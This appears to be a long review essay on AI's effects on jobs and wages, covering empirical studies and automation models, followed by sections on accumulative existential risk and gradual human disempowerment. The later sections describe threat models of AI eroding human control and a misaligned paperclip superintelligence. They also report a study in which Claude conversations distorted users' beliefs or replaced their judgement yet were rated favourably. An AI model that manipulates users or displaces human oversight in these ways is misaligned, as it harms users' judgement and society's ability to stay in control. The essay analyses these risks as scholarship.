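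AI exposure and remote work usually occur together, so estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on the few occupations where they don't. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but have to be on site, while family therapists and lawyers can work from home but are less exposed. Young people lost ground in exposed occupations even among jobs that can't be done from home, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other, since earlier research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

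### Unemployment among new graduates

If AI is closing entry-level jobs, more graduates might be unable to find work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for their first job, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers.

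Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who haven't looked for a job in the past four weeks, so they added graduates who said they wanted one but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

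Longer-term trends also cast doubt on AI as the main cause. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Graduates' advantage in the job market began to shrink in the 2010s, according to Employ America.

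These results can still be consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but she still widens the employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. The household survey is also small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its figures very noisy when they divided workers by age and occupation. An increase in unemployment limited to a few occupations could easily go unnoticed.

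### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

An occupation's exposure only indicates what AI could do there. Researchers can also compare firms and workers that actually use it with similar ones that don't. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours and calculated

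effect of AI = change among users − change among non-users

If, for example, users' earnings rose by 6% after ChatGPT came out and those of comparable non-users rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains.

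Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use neither hired fewer young people nor lost more of them than other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against the view that adopting AI had already displaced young workers, though the records end in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents.

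Work did change in ways that fit the task model. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing the AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

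American data up to early 2026 seem even more favourable. The payments company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs compared AI spending with staff numbers at over 21,000 firms. The heaviest spenders increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after they adopted AI, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). In an OECD survey, employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting them.

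Growth may cause AI spending as much as AI spending causes growth, because a firm with rising sales has money for both software and staff. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't also misses AI's effects on the non-users, such as the translation agency's rivals. If those rivals shrink, the agency looks even better by comparison, while total employment falls. A firm might also stop hiring because it expects to automate the work next year, yet still count as a non-user.

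### Job losses without layoffs

American employers attributed 120,136 planned job cuts to AI between January and September 2026, about 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). In September alone the share was 9%. These figures are based on the reasons employers gave, and an executive may prefer to blame AI rather than admit to weak sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, considers it a scapegoat for downsizing.

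Goldman Sachs attributed 208,000 job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 to AI, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. But the bank had earlier estimated that AI was reducing employment growth by roughly 25,000 jobs a month where it replaced people and adding 9,000 where it assisted them, a net loss of 16,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). If both estimates are roughly right, most of the displacement did not show up as layoffs.

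Job loss from AI could have happened through reduced hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks, and 20 leave each year because they change jobs, are promoted or retire. If the firm replaces only ten, it has 90 clerks a year later without dismissing anyone. The loss falls on the ten people it would otherwise have hired. They don't appear in any layoff announcement and probably don't know the vacancies could have existed. Some will find other work or return to university, so they won't appear in the unemployment figures either. Firms often prefer to cut jobs this way because layoffs require severance pay and lower morale.

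Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the payroll data that firms hired fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, though young workers in those occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before. This alone isn't enough to conclude that AI is the cause. Hiring and departures have fallen across all age groups since 2022, and any slowdown in hiring hits young people hardest because most of them still need to be hired.

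*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment was also 1.5 million below the level it would have reached on its 2005–2019 trend. But that trend is only an extrapolation, and there would be no shortfall if growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year slower even without AI. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes other than AI.

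Even when people lose their jobs, the cause is hard to establish. The survey Goldman Sachs used to study laid-off workers has no questions about AI, so the bank inferred its role from the person's occupation, the use of AI in the industry and whether the employer had eliminated the position. From 2025 onwards, the workers it classed as probably displaced by AI searched for work about a month longer than others, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to still be out of work after a year. The bank found no significant difference between the two groups among people laid off before 2023, which suggests that something changed for these occupations, though not necessarily because of AI.

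### More code, but few more products

Software development is one of the first fields in which AI can do much of the work, so it may indicate what more capable systems will do elsewhere. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who started using AI with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

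Much less reached customers. Developers with the strongest tools produced 180% more code changes but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reported in September. The researchers attribute this to the human steps that remain, such as deciding what to build and checking whether it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, if one gives code and human work equal weight, is

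output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of human work, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had publicly set its developers a target of doubling their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Announcing the target had little immediate effect. Output began to rise when each developer started using AI, and it doubled after about nine months. The number of lines changed grew even faster than the number of pull requests, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller requests to look productive.

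The company's developers produced 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or bugs in new code written by AI. Some of the increase came from developers working more. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

Both studies measure output rather than employment, but they help explain why AI can write so much code without a collapse in the number of programmers. More capable tools could also take over the reviewing and testing that now protect programmers' jobs. The number of jobs would then depend even more on whether people want more software. Demirer and colleagues found little sign of such demand in four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen moderately but total use had not risen.

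## Work and wages if machines could do every task

When an AI took over the drafting at the translation agency, people still had to check the texts, deal with customers and adapt documents to local readers. If an AI could do all of that as well, the agency might win more orders and invent new services, but it could give the new work to the AI too. New tasks have restored demand for labour in the past because, at first, only people could do them.

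*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy moving toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. It breaks work down into very small operations that never change. A new occupation such as prompt engineering, the writing of instructions for language models, only recombines old operations: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. Once machines can do all the operations, they can do any future job.

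### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In the model, tasks differ in complexity, which can be thought of as the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises over time. A machine and a worker are equally productive at those tasks. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

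Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, k the number of machines per worker and A the level of technology. With the elasticity of substitution that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations (0.5), the formulas are

output per worker Y = A / (Φ²/k + (1 − Φ)²)

wage = Y² × (1 − Φ)² / A

They apply until Φ reaches k/(k + 1), after which output is A(k + 1) and the wage is A. The table shows the results for ten machines per worker and A = 1.

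| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first, because what machines make becomes plentiful and human work becomes scarce by comparison. Once machines can do more than about 70% of tasks, workers crowd into so few remaining tasks that one more worker adds little. At 91%, wages collapse even though machines still can't do everything. There are more than enough people for the remaining tasks, so some have to do work that machines can also do, for what a machine would cost, and competition brings everyone else's pay down to the same level.

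Building more machines delays the collapse, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. In a business-as-usual simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages grow almost as fast as output, at about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, after which the economy grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

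The dates depend on the assumptions. Korinek and Suh took the periods of five and 20 years from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. These simulations also hold the level of technology constant. If AI speeds up research, that level rises, and wages can grow quickly even after a collapse.

### What an employer will pay

Pascual Restrepo, who helped develop the task model and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, asks where wages end up in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two premises. Every kind of work becomes possible with a finite amount of computing, and the total amount of computing power grows without limit. The cost of computing then sets a ceiling on pay:

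highest wage = computing needed for an hour of the person's work × price of computing

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a system can do an hour of her work with 100 units of computing at 40 cents each. That costs $40, so her employer keeps her. Better software then does the same work with 50 units, which cost $20. Her employer will now pay her no more than $20 an hour, so she has to take a pay cut or find other work. If the price of computing then halves, the most her employer will pay falls to $10. That limit stays above zero as long as computing is scarce, because each hour she works frees 50 units for other uses.

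She can earn more than the lower ceiling if she has a skill that is harder to replace. If calming angry customers takes the system 150 units an hour, she can earn up to $30 an hour for that, even at the lower price of computing. Her best option is the work that saves the most computing. Both models measure wages by what they buy, and $10 might buy more than $30 did before if AI has made goods much cheaper.

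### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists.

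Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their wages still can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If a potter's wage did, someone would automate the pottery. People keep this work only because so many of them are available to do it that automating it isn't worthwhile.

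Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. If H is the computing needed to replace all human work and Q is the economy's total computing power, then

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Labour gets at most half of all income when computers can do as much as everyone together, and at most 1% when they can do 99 times as much. By this measure, computers are still far from matching everyone together. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all of today's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, which makes the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But AI might need far fewer operations than a brain does for the same work.

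A shrinking share doesn't have to mean lower wages. Restrepo proves that if human work and computing are the only scarce resources, total wages can't fall below what they were before any automation. If a group of workers set up a zone without AI, where they grew food, built houses and treated each other's illnesses as they used to, they could earn their old wages there. In an efficient economy, they must therefore earn at least as much outside it. The guarantee covers workers as a group, so some may still lose.

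Replying to the paper in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find the benefit to workers "much less assured". The proof compares wages with those in an economy without automation, but today's wages already include the gains from a great deal of it. In the table above, the wage is 1.0 with either no automation or full automation, so the guarantee holds, but workers still lose almost four-fifths of their peak wage. With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose to resemble a modern economy, full automation would cut wages by about 64% from their initial level.

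### Comparative advantage when computing is scarce

Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. Suppose a unit of computing produces $1,000 of value if the AI spends an hour as a doctor, and $2,000 if it spends the hour as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. It still makes sense for her to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less than the AI does by working in it. For the same reason, an investor who types quickly may still hire a slower secretary.

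The example explains why the doctor has work, but her pay depends on the price of computing. An hour of her time is worth as much as a fifth of a unit of computing. At $2,000 a unit, that fifth costs $400, so nobody can undercut her and she can charge the full $200. If computing becomes so plentiful that a unit costs $50, the same fifth costs $10, and she can charge no more than that. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but a person's gain may not be enough to live on. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind expects some work to remain for people but warns that the principle can't be used to predict how well it will pay.

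Smith doesn't expect the price of computing to fall that far, because the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for AI's best uses. In Restrepo's basic model, however, doubling the amount of computing eventually doubles the output of everything, so a unit of computing stays worth the same quantity of goods however rich society gets. Wages then stay flat while the economy grows. If AI also does scientific research, better technology raises what each unit can produce, and wages rise with it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether technology can keep improving and partly about whether the supply of computing can keep up with demand. On supply, Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

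Smith's argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* also requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Land and energy don't qualify because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made the city land under stables more valuable for other uses. In an introduction to the essay's 2026 repost, Smith stresses that he never considered good jobs guaranteed, and he supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

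### Robots, land and minerals

Physical limits can help or hurt workers. If AI can design a house but robots can't yet put on the roof, every new house needs a roofer, and roofers' wages may rise sharply. Restrepo covers this case by including energy and machinery in the cost of replacing a person. That cost limits how much roofers can earn, and the limit falls as robots get cheaper.

A shortage of something that neither people nor machines can make is worse for workers. If a thousand robots join ten workers on a farm with a fixed amount of land, each additional worker or robot adds very little to the harvest, so wages fall and the landowner collects the gains. Korinek and Suh added such a fixed resource, which receives 10% of income, to their business-as-usual simulation. Wages, which grew forever without it, peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earned no more than machines,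 even though there were always some tasks that only people could do.

Barnett expects faster innovation to raise wages for a time, but thinks physical limits will eventually slow innovation. Demand from data centres might then push up the price of farmland until people's wages could no longer buy enough food. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails when resources are scarce, but thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the possible loss.

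### Services people want from people

Buyers of some services care whether a person provides them. Few people would watch robots race each other instead of the best human athletes. Chess computers have been better than any human for decades, yet chess between people is still very popular, as Susskind notes. No amount of computing can replace a person when being human is part of the product, so the ceiling on wages doesn't apply to this work.

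Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that much of the economy will move in this direction. When farming became more productive, Americans spent a smaller part of their income on food, and farming's share of the workforce fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. If AI makes most goods cheap, people may spend the savings on teachers, therapists, live performances and handmade objects. Labour's share of income could still fall, but Imas doesn't expect it to reach zero.

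In a rich economy, spending even a small share of income on human services could support high wages. Suppose average income rises from $60,000 to $600,000 and people spend a tenth of it on human services. That comes to $60,000 per person, as much as the entire average income before. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

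It is hard to say how large that share would be. In an experiment Imas describes, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated ones by 21%. This is evidence that people value exclusive human work, but it is little help in predicting what they would pay for an ordinary haircut. Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on a human. A patient who mainly wants to get better might switch to the AI, but a sports fan has no reason to switch to watching machines.

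### Slow adoption

Machines may be able to do a job long before it pays to use them. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The fall in computing costs may also slow. The performance per dollar of standard processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. But better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023.

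In the models, slow adoption delays the final outcome without changing it, but the delay matters to people who have to find new work. Restrepo compares two extremes. If the software exists but computing is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and people have time to move between tasks. If computing is plentiful but the software is missing, the change is abrupt when the software arrives. A specialist might earn $60 an hour because nobody else can do her work, until a new program does it for $20 and her pay drops at once. Meanwhile, people whose work is still hard to automate could earn large premiums, so inequality may rise sharply.

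### What happens without full automation

Some of these results apply well before machines can do everything. An employer won't knowingly pay a person more than an equally good machine costs, so that cost already caps the wages of anyone whose every marketable skill a machine can match. Wages can also fall in a partly automated economy if automation outpaces investment. But the argument that new tasks can't restore demand for labour holds only if machines can do any new task. For labour's share of income to go to zero, machines must be able to do nearly as much, namely all the work that growth depends on, and must become cheap enough to be worth using.

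Papers from 2026 mostly find that wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that this share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019 in the United States. It estimates that further automation would lower the share but raise average wages, though automation might also increase inequality and reduce wages in some sectors. In the table above, this corresponds to an economy that hasn't yet reached the 70% mark.

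*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate conditions for a fall in labour's share of income and a fall in wages. Labour's share falls when the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above one, meaning firms can replace one with the other fairly easily. Wages fall only when the elasticity is above a higher threshold, which is about three if other capital, such as buildings, receives a third of income. In the paper's main scenario, the elasticity lies between the two thresholds, so AI raises wages while labour's share shrinks. If machines can do everything workers do, the elasticity is infinite, so the wage gain doesn't extend to full automation unless investment in other capital or better technology offsets the downward pressure on wages.

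*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models jobs as consisting of several tasks. As the economy approaches full automation, total labour income and the number of jobs done by people fall at the same rate. If both fall by half, average pay among those still employed stays the same. Average pay could therefore look healthy while most people had no work. All three papers are theoretical about AI's future effects, and no economy has yet come close enough to full automation to test them.

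### Who owns the machines

Average income can rise while most people get poorer. For example, if 100 people each earn $40,000 in wages, and one of them also owns all the machines, which bring in $2 million, the average income is $60,000. If full automation then cuts wages to $15,000 and raises income from the machines to $18.5 million, the average rises to $200,000, but the other 99 people each lose more than 60% of their income.

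If they had all owned equal shares in the machines, each would now receive $200,000. A 13.5% tax on the machines' income could also make up for the loss. Divided equally, it would give everyone $25,000, bringing the 99 back to $40,000. Restrepo mentions a universal income of this kind, as well as treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. Barnett's forecast likewise concerns only wages, and he expects that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if nobody could live on a wage.

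Governments could instead slow automation to protect wages. Korinek and Suh simulate a planner who does this from the fourteenth year of the 20-year scenario, choosing the pace at which wages grow fastest. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. Redistribution would leave far more to share, at least in a model where taxes don't discourage investment.

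Workers could also try to become owners of the machines by saving, but they would have to save while their wages were still high. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway* describes an economy that still employs people but no longer draws on their savings to pay for new machines. Redistribution has a similar timing problem, because the machines' owners would have to accept it, and people may have less political influence once nobody needs their work.

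## How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

If people lose political influence once nobody needs their work, they may never get it back. Some researchers think that such losses, together with the other harms AI already does, could add up to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can end. A disaster that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors could eventually rebuild. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also uses Ord's definition.

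### One blow or a slow build-up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe would be an abrupt, huge event, usually caused by a superintelligence. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the world's resources, including people, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh cites Ord, who takes an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", as a supporter of this view. The accumulative hypothesis, which she defends, is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

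Both hypotheses allow for a sudden end. A superintelligence might overpower a healthy society, whereas the final event in an accumulative catastrophe might be one that the same society would have survived twenty years earlier, before smaller harms weakened it.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries about extinction "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethical harms of AI, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

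### How a small fault could spread

Kasirzadeh divides the accumulative process into four steps: a disturbance, its spread through connected systems, its amplification, and a sudden transition once it passes a threshold. For example, a trading program sells shares by mistake. Other programs detect the falling price and sell too, which lowers the price further and causes more sales. If enough banks lose money, they may stop lending to one another, and the falling market then stops working altogether.

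A simple model of cascades shows why the state of the system can matter more than the size of the first fault. Suppose each failure causes an average of r further failures. If r is below 1, the expected total is

total failures = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two in all, counting the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.98 it is fifty. Above 1, the cascade can keep growing until there is little left to fail. Suppose a minor harm, such as a hospital giving up its paper records, raises r by 0.01. The expected total hardly changes if r was 0.5, but it doubles from fifty failures to a hundred if r was 0.98.

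Kasirzadeh gives no values for the critical thresholds and leaves them to later research, so nobody can tell from her argument how close society is to one. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that its complexity is an advantage, because the world is complex too. She recommends computer simulations and monitoring for early signs of instability. Both would help, but the hypothesis is hard to test until someone estimates the thresholds, because even if society holds up for another ten years, the threshold could be far away or close.

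### A thought experiment about 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In one scenario for 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can't tell a friend's message from an imitation. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance that authoritarian states pioneered, so people censor themselves even when nobody is watching.

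In one scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new ones have appeared, because AI systems do their own maintenance and even creative development. Plans for a universal basic income have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Trading programs make markets more volatile. AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny, and few people have any privacy left.

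Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that an irreversible collapse would be possible.

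She doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Some of it goes far beyond present evidence, since AI has so far displaced few workers and the effect of a persuasive chatbot mostly fades within months. The trigger is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. Measuring what the accumulated harms contribute would require comparing the same attack with and without the preceding years of decline.

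### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no trigger and no hostile AI. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human work and thought.

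Firms grow and sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people get that money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A strike by half the workforce would reduce its revenue by 40%. If AI companies later supply 95% of the revenue and workers supply the other 5%, the same strike would reduce it by only 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or join a coup. Automated forces could remove that limit on a dictator's power.

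Cultural ideas spread through people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Competition pushes firms and states to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that keeps human officers may fear one that doesn't. People also stop training for work they expect AI to do soon, which makes them easier to replace. Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxed income from AI and paid everyone a share, people would have money again, but they would depend on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

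Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay rich and comfortable but have less and less say in where society is going. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative version as an enormous loss of human potential.

### Collapse and drift compared

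The two arguments share the idea that harms in one part of society make others worse, but they predict different catastrophes.

| | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Infrastructure, markets, trust and public order | People's influence over institutions that keep working |
| How fast | Years of erosion, then a rapid collapse | Gradually, perhaps without any crisis |
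| Why it might be irreversible | Failures in many sectors at once prevent a coordinated recovery | People no longer have the economic or political power to regain control |

The warning signs would therefore differ too. A society on Kasirzadeh's path would suffer more blackouts, unemployment and unrest. On the path Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy might boom while crime fell and public services improved. They propose measures that could still reveal the problem, such as AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, and how much money it spends without supervision.

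Nobody knows which values of these measures would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list finding tipping points as a research priority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that the loss of control could be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a shorter chain, in which widespread AI use leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. In this model, much of the protection has to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. These measures would prevent poverty but would not by themselves restore the influence people had as workers.

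### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim: AI could be an existential risk factor, which doesn't require it to bring down society or take it over. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

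Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a war this century, and a 5% chance that the war, if it happens, destroys humanity's potential. War then contributes 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. If competition over AI raises the chance of war to 14%, that contribution rises to 0.7 points, an increase of 0.2 points that doesn't require any AI system to attack anyone.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe by shifting power. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may neglect safety, build autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. Technology companies may become too powerful for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms pay for the news they distribute, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. AI surveillance also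 gives states more power over their citizens.

These effects don't depend on future breakthroughs, which makes the argument easier to defend than a forecast of collapse. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits and don't try to calculate its net effect. AI might help people detect a pandemic earlier or verify an arms treaty, so on balance it could reduce existential risk.

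### Whether everyone would lose power

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues often accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that if machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. The owners would still decide what to buy, so firms would still produce things for people. The leaders of states and AI companies would also have little reason to give up control. On this view, a few people are more likely to end up with nearly all the power. The essay's guess is that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power while AI does what its users intend.

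That would be little comfort to everyone else. If nobody could ever end those few people's rule, it might also count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which includes permanent dystopias. So the objection is more about who would hold power than about how much danger an ordinary citizen would face.

In *Gradual disempowerment*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter asked for one plausible story in which shareholders and politicians lose control too. The commenter wanted to know what would stop a candidate from winning an election by pointing out that people are starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. A co-author had already replied that shareholders know little about what their companies do, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. The commenter answered that shareholders still get the profits. The co-author expected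 the dispute to depend mainly on AI rights. If AI systems could own property, their income would no longer have to go to people.

Several critics also expect that people with truthful and obedient AI assistants would learn of the danger in time. Another commenter doubts this, because an assistant that does what its user wants may also respect the user's wish not to think about an unpleasant subject. It would then give people no more foresight than they already have.

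Some evidence supports this doubt. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word, and a few regretted it later. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average.

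Such conversations also became more common in the ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, and the increase may have come from a change in which users left ratings. Their study concerns individuals, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over governments or the economy, but it suggests that customers won't reliably choose the assistants that protect their judgement.

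### Resistance and repair

Societies don't just absorb damage. They repair power stations, pass laws and vote governments out. Suppose that AI adds five points of damage to society every year, that collapse begins at 60 points, and that society repairs a fixed share of the existing damage each year:

damage next year = (1 − repair rate) × damage this year + 5

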